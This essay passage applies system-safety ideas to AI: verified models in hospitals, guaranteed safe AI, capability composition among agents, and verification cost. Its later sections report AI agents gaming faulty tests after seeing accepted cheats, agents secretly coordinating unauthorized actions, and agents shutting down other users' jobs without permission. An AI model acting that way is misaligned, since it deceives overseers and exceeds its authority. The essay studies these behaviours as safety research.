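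Safeguards can also fail without drift. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. They were off from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic's later review found no clearly concerning misuse.

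These safeguards had never worked on those platforms, so a search for gradual change would not have revealed the problem. In Leveson's terms, the assumption that people were operating the system as designed was false from the start. Regularly sending a prohibited test question through each platform could have revealed the problem in the first week.

### Is drift visible only in hindsight?

Critics can object that drift could explain any accident. If people never follow rules exactly, as Rasmussen says, an investigator can always find a history of small deviations. Leveson writes that in hindsight nearly every major accident shows this kind of drift. This supports the theory only if organizations without accidents drift less.

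Suppose investigators found neglected maintenance at 90 percent of plants that had a major accident, but 60 percent of the other plants neglect maintenance too. If one plant in a thousand has a major accident each year, the risk at a plant that neglects maintenance would be only about 1.5 in a thousand. These figures are made up, and researchers who study only accidents cannot replace them with real ones because they have no data on the other plants.

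Rasmussen's model can also accommodate the opposite result. Airlines compete fiercely on cost, yet flying has become much safer over the decades. A supporter of the model can say that regulation and professional pride were strong enough to counteract the cost pressure. That may well be true, but if the model attributes crashes to drift and their absence to counter-pressure, it makes no prediction until somebody measures the two pressures separately.

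The claim that people can see drift only in hindsight is harder to defend. Auditors at Bhopal recorded most of the dangerous practices two years before the disaster. Anthropic measured a fall in attention without waiting for an accident, and Krasnovsky's method requires engineers to declare their limits before they take any measurements. Researchers still mostly lack evidence of how well such measurements predict losses. Leveson concedes that warning signs may be recognizable only afterward, and her 2015 paper proposes a method without testing whether companies that adopt it have fewer accidents. For a fair test, researchers would need to record the indicators at many similar plants, wait several years, and compare the plants that had accidents with those that did not.

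People can still disagree about whether an organization has crossed a limit it declared in advance. Fortune (2026) reports that outside experts accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards that its own rules required once a model reached a "high" level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that this model had not demonstrated that ability.

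## From a verified AI model to a safe system

A plant that drifts toward danger starts out meeting the assumptions in its safety analysis. A hospital that installs a verified AI model may fail to meet them on the first day, even if the proof contains no mistakes. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Safety is freedom from losses.
2. Whether a model's output leads to a loss depends on users, tools, institutions and other systems.
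3. A proof about a model covers only the model and whatever environment its assumptions describe.

The conclusion is that the proof alone does not show that the deployed system is safe.

Suppose a company has proved that no single order from its model exceeds 4 grams of paracetamol (acetaminophen) a day, the usual limit for an adult. After an operation, the surgical team asks the model to treat a patient's pain, and it orders 1 gram four times a day. That evening another team asks it to treat her fever, and it orders 1 gram three times a day. The nurses follow both orders. She gets 7 grams a day, enough to endanger her liver, although each order is within the limit and the proof is correct.

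### The dose limit and the patient

The company's proof is about a number, but the loss would be liver damage. *Implementation and outcome of an electronic tool for detection of paracetamol overdose* (Cabrera-Diaz, Zaugg and colleagues, 2020) shows how loosely the two can be linked. The study covered 13,196 adults given the drug at a Swiss hospital in 2017. The product information sets a second limit of 60 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, so a patient who weighs 45 kilograms should get no more than 2.7 grams a day.

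Of the 525 patients who weighed less than 50 kilograms, 158 exceeded the limit for their weight, but only 21 received more than 4 grams in a day. So at least 137 patients had an overdose that the company's proof would have allowed.

Exceeding a limit is only a hazard, not a loss. The researchers found no signs of liver damage after the largest overdoses or the repeated ones, though they had later blood tests for only five of those cases.

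The company could add body weight to its specification and prove that the model meets the new version. That would be a better proof, but somebody who knew about small patients would have to ask for it.

### What happens to the order

The order for 3 grams would have been harmless if the patient had not just had surgery. Nothing in the order itself distinguishes the two cases, which is the second premise.

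At the Swiss hospital, 2,292 patients (17.4 percent) received more than 4 grams of paracetamol on at least one day. In 87.9 percent of cases, the cause was a switch from intravenous to oral doses. For example, a patient might get a gram by drip at midnight and another at 6 a.m., and then start on a gram in tablets every six hours from 8 a.m. Either schedule alone provides 4 grams a day, but on the day of the switch the patient gets 5. In another 8.7 percent of cases, the patient received an extra dose that no standing order covered.

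Duplicate prescriptions, as in the imaginary hospital, accounted for less than 2.9 percent. The example is therefore unusual in its details, but most of the real overdoses also came from combinations of separate treatments. A limit on each order would have prevented few of them, perhaps because the doctors already kept each order within the limit. If a model took over the ordering, the proof would give the hospital reason to expect that each order would still be within the limit.

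### What the proof covers

The company proved that d ≤ 4 for every order, where d is the daily dose in grams. Two such orders can add up to 8. The company could instead have the model look up r, the amount the patient is already due to receive, and prove that

d ≤ 4 − r.

After the surgical team's order, r is 4 and the model can order nothing more. But if both teams ask at the same moment, the model may find r = 0 both times and order 7 grams again. The hospital can prevent this by processing requests one at a time. The proof still depends on a complete record, so it fails if the patient takes tablets she brought from home. Each improvement replaces an unstated condition with one that the hospital, not the company, has to keep true. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly says that formal verification provides a complete guarantee "given specified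 assumptions".

A proof can leave out something important even when no institution is involved. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers proposed replacing its large table of rules with 45 small neural networks, which choose among five commands, from a strong left turn to a strong right turn. Most researchers who verified these networks studied single decisions. For example, they checked whether a network commands a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. But whether the aircraft collide also depends on how they move and on what the networks command over the following seconds.

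In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backward from collisions, which they defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. They divided all such situations into small groups, calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier, and ran the networks to see whether they would have given the command that led from there to the later position. They repeated this until no earlier position was possible or the aircraft were too far apart for the system to be active. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and directions.

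The analysis assumed perfect sensors, instant turns, and another aircraft that flew in a straight line, all of which favoured the networks. Bak and Tran still found collisions, and confirmed that they also happened without the rounding. The system was an early prototype, so we can infer little about later versions from this result. The result is also a success for formal methods, because a systematic analysis revealed the flaw once it included the motion of the aircraft.

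All three premises hold up, but the conclusion is narrow. The hospital could still be safe, because a pharmacist might catch every double order. A larger proof that covers the ordering system and the record as well as the model might also succeed.

### Is safety a property of a model?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the broader claim that, with a few exceptions, questions about AI safety cannot be asked or answered by considering a model alone.

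Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern is deliberate misuse. A phishing email may contain only a request to open an attachment before a deadline. The attachment is the harmful part, and the model writing the email never receives it. To refuse such requests, a model would also have to refuse to write ordinary business email. Similarly, someone spreading disinformation can ask a model for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context later. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. They say their argument also applies to accidents, but less strongly.

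The part of the argument that depends on missing context is weaker for AI agents. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has the whole plan in its context. But an attacker can divide the work among separate conversations that each look harmless, much as the two hospital teams divided the patient's treatment.

In May, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system around it. Choosing well takes skill, and he thinks blanket statements that rule out either one don't help.

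The two sides use "model property" differently. Narayanan and Kapoor ask where we can look to tell whether something is safe, while O'Keefe asks where we should make the fix. Both can be right. Resonance frequency, for example, is a property of a whole circuit, but an engineer can change it by swapping one capacitor.

A correction to the original essay supports O'Keefe. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed nonconsensual sexual images as an exception, a type of content that is harmful whatever the context. They withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person in the image has consented. They still think it is worth making a model refuse all nude images, because that would hinder legitimate users much less than refusing all emails would. So a rule inside the model can be the best available measure even when the danger depends on facts outside it.

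### The same model in different places

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, draws on accidents and public administration to reach a conclusion close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. His *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies seven lessons from Leveson's book to AI. In one of his cases, a Tesla driver using Autopilot in Florida in May 2016 died when a lorry crossed the highway in front of the car and the car did not brake. Federal investigators found that the automation had not been designed to recognize a crossing lorry and that it let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Proving that the automation met its specification would not have fixed either problem.

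His other main case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many lost their homes or cars. Dobbe argues that the designers should have treated the effect of a false accusation on a family as part of the process they were controlling. They would then have seen the need for a proper way to contest the system's classifications.

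These cases show that important constraints were missing, but not that Leveson's methods would have revealed them beforehand. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) also recommends STAMP for AI, but lists as an open question whether STAMP's usefulness in other fields carries over to AI. Some early evidence suggests that it does. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) mentions a team that applied STPA to a machine-learning system for monitoring prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found hazards in both that nobody had recognized.

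Companies that develop general AI models have mostly approached safety by testing what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack or evade human control, before anyone knows where people will use it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this *upstream* safety. Traditional safety engineering, which is *downstream*, studies a particular system in a particular place. A humanoid robot in a care home, for example, must limit its force because it touches frail people who may move unpredictably. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance workers, who need a way to disable the robot before they approach it.

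The ability to act autonomously is not by itself a downstream hazard. McDermid and colleagues point out that a model could use it to do harm, to search for signs of cancer or to make pictures of cats.

The three researchers also describe the difficulty of analysing a part without knowing where it will be used, which a carmakers' standard allows. One of them advised on an electric motor that might drive a single wheel or a whole axle, alone or with other motors. Covering all the possible arrangements was harder than analysing one actual car. A general AI model has far more possible uses than a motor, so analysing every use is infeasible.

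McDermid and colleagues want the two kinds of work to inform each other. For the dose model, the company would tell the hospital that its proof requires a complete record and one request at a time, and the hospital would reply with which of these it could not provide.

### Guarding a component that nobody understands

The company at least has a proof, which nobody has for most large AI models. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how engineers can justify using a component whose workings they don't understand.

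Testing alone is not enough for the most dangerous uses. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n without failing is about one half. Airliners must have no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which is roughly 115,000 years. Engineers therefore also study the design. If they are 95 percent confident from this analysis that a system has no faults, they can expect about 10n more hours without a failure after the first n.

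Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can currently get this kind of understanding of a neural network. They recommend a *dependability* approach, in which engineers trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler programs that check or limit what it does. In the alternative, a *trustworthiness* approach, engineers try to make the AI itself deserve trust through careful training, internal filters and automated examination. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that engineers will often need both. For example, a program that guards a self-driving car has to recognize other vehicles, which itself requires AI.

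A hospital should be an easier case, because a short program can add up a patient's doses without recognizing anything. The Swiss hospital had a program that checked the record for new doses every five minutes, calculated each patient's total over 24 hours, and sent alerts to a pharmacist. It flagged 34 of the 39 patients who received more than 5 grams in a day, but only 28 percent of the 2,276 who received more than 4 grams and up to 5.

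Cabrera-Diaz and colleagues traced most of the second group's missed cases to how staff recorded doses, which they could enter up to an hour before the patient took them. The program found these early entries but left them out of the total because the patient had not yet taken the dose. The program also averaged 178 alerts a day, too many to send to doctors without a pharmacist checking them first.

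A guard can therefore fail for the same kind of reason as a proof. Bloomfield and Rushby say that assumptions about the environment are often the most difficult and error-prone part of the whole engineering process. They divide that process into several tasks, which for the dose model would look like this:

- Show that the requirements protect patients. The total dose must stay within a limit that suits each patient.
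- Show that the specifications of the parts satisfy the requirements. Together, the model, the record and the ordering system must keep the total within the limit.
- Show that each part meets its specification.
- Show that anything else in the system, such as an unused function in a software library, does no unacceptable harm.

The company's proof completes the third task for one part.

### Putting the hospital into the proof

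Supporters of *guaranteed safe AI* want to extend the proof to the other tasks. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the AI satisfies the specification in the world model, or at least puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

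This approach accepts the third premise and tries to overcome it. Dalrymple and colleagues say a world model lets us verify how a system's inputs relate to outcomes, whereas without one we can verify only how they relate to its outputs. For the dose model, the world model would describe how orders become doses and how doses affect the liver, and the specification could limit the probability of liver damage.

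Their definition requires the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification, so a hospital model that left out the second team would not qualify. Such an omission seems easy to make. In their own sketch of a medical diagnosis agent, the world model covers the human body and the environmental causes of disease, but they don't mention wards, patient records or other prescribers. The sketch is a few lines long, and a real project would presumably add more.

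People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of things that each person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them, without estimating how likely each one is. Suppose the patient might take up to 1 gram of her own tablets each day. The hospital can then order at most

4 − 1 = 3 grams.

If she might take any amount, no order is safe, not even ordering nothing. If the world model assumes that she takes none, the proof is easy, but its conclusion may not hold for her. Someone who knows the patients has to decide what to include in the model.

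The world may be too complex for anyone to build an accurate enough model. Dalrymple and colleagues have three answers to this.

They say that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If its chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a policy proved safe over n steps has at least a (1 − ε)ⁿ chance of being safe in reality. The Swiss hospital gave 234,418 doses in a year. If we treat each dose as a step and ε is one in a million, the chance of a safe year is at least 79 percent. The formula is sound, but somebody has to justify the value of ε, and no proof about the AI can do that.

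They also argue that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't seem to follow, because an attacker needs to predict only the results of one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover everything that might happen. The argument also doesn't apply to the hospital, where a patient can be harmed without anyone planning it.

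Dalrymple and colleagues' best answer is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. An explicit assumption can still be false, but people know what to check. They propose that software do some of this checking while the AI is running, and hand control to a backup system when the world model appears to be wrong. The backup also has to be safe, so one used in a hospital can't simply stop all pain relief whenever a record looks odd.

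Bloomfield and Rushby call guaranteed safe AI speculative, and its supporters have since changed their plans. Dalrymple went on to lead the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that AI had improved faster than he expected. He therefore dropped a plan to fund specialized AI systems for this work and expanded development of general tools for mathematical proof. The leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

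Dalrymple has since become an adviser to the programme. Its new director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that the world had become less likely to reach a timely agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers". The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

A firewall is a sensible place to start, because engineers can describe data packets far more exactly than they can describe patients. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine. Part of the programme therefore studies who should decide what risks are acceptable.

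### What one component can and cannot do

Rushby writes in *Composition of Critical Properties* that no single component makes an airplane safe, but "a single component can easily make it unsafe".

The asymmetry comes from what "safe" and "unsafe" mean. An aircraft is safe only if none of the flights it might make ends in a loss, and that depends on every part and on how the parts interact. It is unsafe if even one of those flights does, and a cracked wing alone could cause that. Similarly, a model that sometimes orders 40 grams of paracetamol could make a hospital unsafe, but keeping every order to 4 grams or less would not be enough to make the hospital safe.

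The word "can" in Rushby's remark matters because a bad component makes the system unsafe only if nothing else catches its errors. If the ordering system reliably blocks any total above the limit, even a model that outputs 40 grams will not cause an overdose. The proof about the model is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for safety.

The proof is still useful. A hospital that relies on the ordering system alone has one safeguard, and the Swiss hospital's experience shows that a simple program can miss most of the cases it was meant to find. With the proof, an excessive order can get through only if the ordering system misses it and the company's assumptions also fail. Engineers can also use the proof as one of the guarantees in an assume-guarantee contract.

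Proofs of this kind have an advantage over tests, because a developer can train a model to do well on a known test. *Controllable AI* (2026) points out that a certificate can hold for any prompt and can specify when it might fail. The paper describes certificates for individual features or layers of a model, and presents extending them to a full system as a future step.

A proof also narrows the search for the cause of an accident. If a patient gets 7 grams, investigators can rule out that the model ordered it all at once and look at how the orders combined. But they first have to know that the hospital was running the model the company verified. Ammann raises this as a general problem, since anyone who receives a proof needs a reason to believe that it applies to the system they are dealing with.

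Researchers have tried to solve part of that problem with cryptography. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a way for developers to prove that an agent ran a particular safety filter before it replied. Users no longer have to take the developer's word that the filter ran. The filter may still miss something harmful, and the paper warns developers not to advertise the result as a proof of safety.

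### Could a model property be enough everywhere?

Dalrymple and colleagues use a scale for world models on which the strongest type of guarantee needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. They think such a guarantee might be feasible for a sensor, but not for social phenomena.

No property of a model could make every environment safe, because some are unsafe already. If a hospital's doctors handwrite orders for 8 grams, the patients are in danger whatever the model does. A more reasonable aim is for the model never to make a safe environment unsafe. Ammann gives a similar example, a specification that limits the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing.

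Requiring a model to be harmless in every environment is too much to ask if "every" is taken literally. Suppose a model can output the word "yes". Someone could connect it to a chemical plant that is safe as long as no message arrives, but opens the wrong valve when it receives that word. The same construction works for any other output that can reach a machine or a person, so only a model that never produces anything would be harmless in all such environments.

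The construction does not apply when the output itself is the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor give sexual images of children as an example of content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it. A model proven never to produce such images would not cause that loss anywhere. The guarantee would cover only this loss, and people could still produce the images with other models. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a physical counterpart, a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That guarantee would hold in any laboratory, but only for the pathogens it specifies.

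For most other losses, a company can realistically hope for a proof that covers a broad class of environments. For example, it might show that its model keeps patients within both dose limits at any hospital that weighs its patients, keeps a complete record of everything they take, processes orders one at a time, and gives only the doses ordered. That could save thousands of hospitals from repeating the analysis, but each would still have to check whether it met these conditions. The Swiss hospital would not have met them in 2017, because it had no recorded weight for about 8 percent of the patients who received paracetamol.

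## Combining AI agents that are each safe alone

Suppose a hospital buys two AI agents. One can read patient records but cannot contact anyone outside the hospital. The other can send email to any address but cannot open the records. The hospital tests each agent alone and finds that neither can leak a patient's record. It then lets the agents exchange messages to arrange appointments. Now the first agent can pass a record to the second, which can email it to a stranger.

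Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns cases like this into a theorem.

### A proof with three capabilities

A *capability* is something a system can do, such as query a database. A *rule* adds a new capability only when the system has all the capabilities the rule requires. In Spera's travel agent example, the system can work out the best price only once it has the customer's profile, a list of flights and a list of hotels.

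The *closure* of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything a system starting with A can eventually do. To calculate it, we start with A, add the result of every rule whose preconditions are all present, and repeat until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

For the hospital, let u₁ be reading records, u₂ be emailing outsiders, and f be the forbidden capability of sending records to outsiders. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together provide f. Then

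cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

Each agent lacks one of the rule's two preconditions, so neither can fire it alone. Together they have both, so they reach f. Combining two safe sets has therefore produced an unsafe one, which completes the proof.

The result depends on having a rule with at least two preconditions. If every rule had only one, we could trace anything the pair achieved back through the rules to a single starting capability. Whichever agent had that capability could have achieved the same thing alone, so two safe agents would always make a safe pair.

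Rules with several preconditions seem to be common. Spera examined 900 records, taken from two public benchmarks, of AI systems using several software tools to carry out ordinary tasks like planning a trip. In 42.6 percent of the records, at least one step needed two or more capabilities at once. The share was 47.4 percent in one benchmark and 36.5 percent in the other. In the first, an automatic procedure identified these steps and two people checked a tenth of the records. These figures measure how often agents need to combine capabilities, but not how often combining two safe agents produces a dangerous pair.

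### How far the theorem goes

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old. Logicians have long known that combining two sets of facts can produce conclusions that neither set supports alone, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine permissions. The application to AI agents is new. Spera works for the company Minerva CQ, and according to a footnote, a provisional patent covers the paper's methods, so there is a commercial interest in the subject.

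The paper's further claim that better component design cannot fix the problem is too strong. The hospital could replace the email agent with one that cannot send anything taken from a patient record, and the rule would no longer apply. The theorem shows that "this agent cannot leak records by itself" is the wrong property to check. An assume-guarantee contract would also have to state what the agent assumes about the agents around it.

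Another solution is to check the agents together. If the hospital knows all the rules, it can put both agents' capabilities into one set and calculate the closure, which a computer can do quickly. One calculation is enough even for a large group. Twenty agents can form more than a million different groups, but in Spera's model removing an agent never adds a capability, so if all twenty are safe together, every smaller group is safe too.

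A related problem, recognizing a *minimal* unsafe set, is easier than Spera claims. An unsafe set is minimal if removing any single capability makes it safe. The paper says this problem is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method is known, but we can solve it by calculating the closure of the whole set, then calculating it again with each capability left out. For a set of 30 capabilities, that takes 31 quick calculations. Listing *all* the minimal unsafe sets can still take a very long time, because there may be a huge number of them.

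As with contracts, the difficult part is finding the rules, because the calculation can't help with one that nobody wrote down.

The model also assumes that capabilities never lapse. Suppose the first agent loses its access to records at six o'clock and the second gets its email account at seven. The model still predicts a leak, which is correct only if the first agent kept a copy of a record. Because a new capability can only add to the closure, a new agent can never make a group safer in this model, even if its only job is to block dangerous emails.

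Finally, closure describes what agents can do, not how likely they are to do it. An agent may be able to break a rule alone but rarely do so until it works with others.

### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this change in behaviour, with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent. *Reward hacking* means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it.

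Each agent received a programming problem with several tests. One test had the wrong expected answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions prohibited writing code to suit particular tests and required the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer for that test's input.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent of them cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 or 16. Each team shared a file showing the code that each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

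Rejecting the cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats still cheated. After a warning from an honest agent, only 20 percent of agents cheated if the system had not yet ruled on the cheat, compared with 82 percent if the system had already accepted it.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the system did not label any code as accepted. Where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over the next three rounds. Across all the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

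The effect did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. But in a smaller experiment where each agent went on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty file.

Cheating on a programming test causes no loss by itself, but a company that used the tests to decide which programs to install would install programs that give wrong answers.

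### Was it the group or the agents?

These results could come from the interaction among the agents or from a flaw that each agent already had. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing this by changing one feature of the interaction at a time, such as what agents can see or the order in which they act, and checking whether the group's behaviour changes. Several of Vaid's experiments do this, and part of the apparent group effect disappears.

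In the first round of the team experiment, 33 percent of agents cheated, even though the shared file was still empty. The cause was a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When lone agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team members saw an empty file without the sentence, only 4 of 68 did. Vaid describes the early cheating as emerging spontaneously in teams, but being in a team did not cause it.

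The effect of seeing a cheat is more robust. Adding one accepted cheat to the file raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 percent for the older GPT-4.1, and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. But the cheat did not have to come from a teammate. When the file presented it as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when the file attributed it to a teammate.

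A tester could therefore have found most of this weakness with a single agent and a planted file. The weakness also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The team created the conditions that exposed a weakness the susceptible models already had. A company that tested those models only on empty files would have badly underestimated how often they would cheat at work.

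One result is harder to explain by copying, because the agents had seen no one cheat. When agents saw six honest teammates whose correct code had failed the faulty test, 14 percent cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty file.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) discusses real incidents in which agents secretly coordinated to do things nobody had authorized. In one case, the agents cited what their peers were doing as a reason to continue. But Anderson thinks these agents would probably not have found one another's messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, which may have made them easier to influence. He stresses that much about the case is still unclear.

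### Agents that serve different people

Groups of agents can also do badly even when no agent breaks a rule. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied teams of agents that each served a different user but had to share a resource, such as a calendar or a budget. They compared these teams with a *coordinator*, a single agent that served all the users, across five models and 77 simulated scenarios.

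One set of scenarios took place in a fully booked clinic. To get an urgent patient seen in time, an agent had to move someone's routine appointment and then find that person a new one. A case counted as a success only if both patients got appointments. When the information about each patient arrived over several calls, a coordinator using Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 84.6 percent of cases and a team in 70.2 percent. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 92.6 and 56.9 percent.

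In another set, between four and sixteen researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. The Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64 percent of the best possible result. A team achieved 30 percent when its members could exchange messages and 7 percent when they could not. Many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen.

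Good behaviour by each agent did not always produce a good result for the group. Agents using GPT and Qwen models often shut down or shrank other users' jobs without permission, while Opus 5 agents never did. Yet runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, presumably because it freed up resources for more valuable work. More communication did not always help either. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded more often when the agents could not message each other (81.0 percent against 69.5 percent), though they could still share information through patients' notes.

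The coordinator used the same model as the team, so a lack of ability can't explain the gap. Having everyone's information in one place explains only part of the coordinator's advantage. When Opus 5 teams failed to book a patient in time and the facts had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80 percent of cases. The agents often booked these patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

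Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent to offer urgent patients only a same-day visit, and added two other instructions. The Opus 5 teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, higher than the 84.3 percent that the coordinator had reached without the extra instructions. Changing the individual agents improved the group's performance, but the researchers had to watch the whole clinic to learn which instructions the agents needed.

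In scenarios where people shared a food order or booked a trip together, the best remedy was to change the platform rather than the agents. An agent would often place the order before reading a message about what another user wanted. In STAMP terms, it acted on an outdated process model. In reruns of cases where the Opus 5 teams had ignored the user's request, the teams honoured it 45.5 percent of the time with no changes, and 73.1 percent of the time when the platform blocked each order until the agent had read its messages.

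The experiments were all simulated, and they measured how well groups of agents served their users, not how often the groups caused harm. In a real clinic, though, a missed urgent appointment could harm a patient.

### The flash crash of 2010

Automated traders provided an earlier and much more expensive example. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones industrial average fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly wiping out $1 trillion, according to CNNMoney's *SEC CFTC flash crash* (2010). The official report, as quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), found that major stock indices were already down more than 4 percent that day when they fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as fast.

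That afternoon, an investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth more than $4 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of a US stock index. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, were among the first buyers. As trading volume rose, the program sold faster.

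Suppose traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute and the program sells 900 in the next. If the fast traders then resell contracts to one another and the volume rises to 40,000 a minute, the program sells 3,600, even though nobody new wants to keep them. These numbers are invented, but on the actual day the program sold about 35,000 contracts in less than 14 minutes, or more than 2,500 a minute. Within the previous year, the firm had made a similar sale using some manual trading and a program that also took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took five hours, or about 250 a minute.

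Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, found from records of individual transactions that the most active high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. In an earlier version, which covered more than 15,000 accounts, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made prices more volatile by the way they responded to the selling. The selling program followed its instructions. Chilton (2010), then a commissioner of the agency that regulates US futures markets, said in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

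In this respect, the crash looks like a component interaction accident. But one component, the selling program, also had an obvious weakness that a reviewer could have found without knowing anything about the other traders, by asking what the program would do if prices collapsed. Traders were also already nervous about European debt before the sale began.

Spera's closure check would have missed the danger, because nobody gained a new capability that afternoon. The traders could already buy and sell, and the trouble came from how much they sold and how fast. After the crash, US regulators introduced new rules on circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply. A circuit breaker can stop a harmful interaction even if nobody understands the cause. People who run groups of AI agents could do the same, for example by pausing all the agents when their combined spending passes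 a limit.

### The cost of verifying several agents

A circuit breaker limits the damage after something has gone wrong. To prove beforehand that nothing can go wrong, engineers have to consider everything the agents might do together. If each of eight agents can be in ten states, the group can have up to 100 million (10⁸) combined states.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and controlling agents based on language models. They also collected theoretical results on how the cost of verification grows:

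| What engineers want to check | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Whether one agent has a property | Polynomial in the size of its model |
| Whether several agents running together have a property | PSPACE-complete in the size of the separate models |
| Whether some of the agents can force an outcome, if all of them see everything | Polynomial in the size of the joint model |
| The same, for more complicated goals over time | 2EXPTIME-complete |
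| Whether some of the agents can force an outcome, if each sees only part of the situation and remembers all it has seen | Undecidable |

Every known method for solving *PSPACE-complete* problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the input. The time needed for *2EXPTIME-complete* problems can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the input. That is about 4 billion when n is 5, and more than 4 billion times as much when n is 6. A problem is *undecidable* if no program can give the right answer in every case.

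The third row is less encouraging than it looks because the computation required is polynomial in the size of the *joint* model, which may already have 100 million states. Dantas and colleagues add that agents usually cannot observe one another's internal reasoning, so the last row describes them more realistically. That row strictly applies only to agents with unlimited memory, and a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. But the number of possible texts is so large that this limit helps little in practice.

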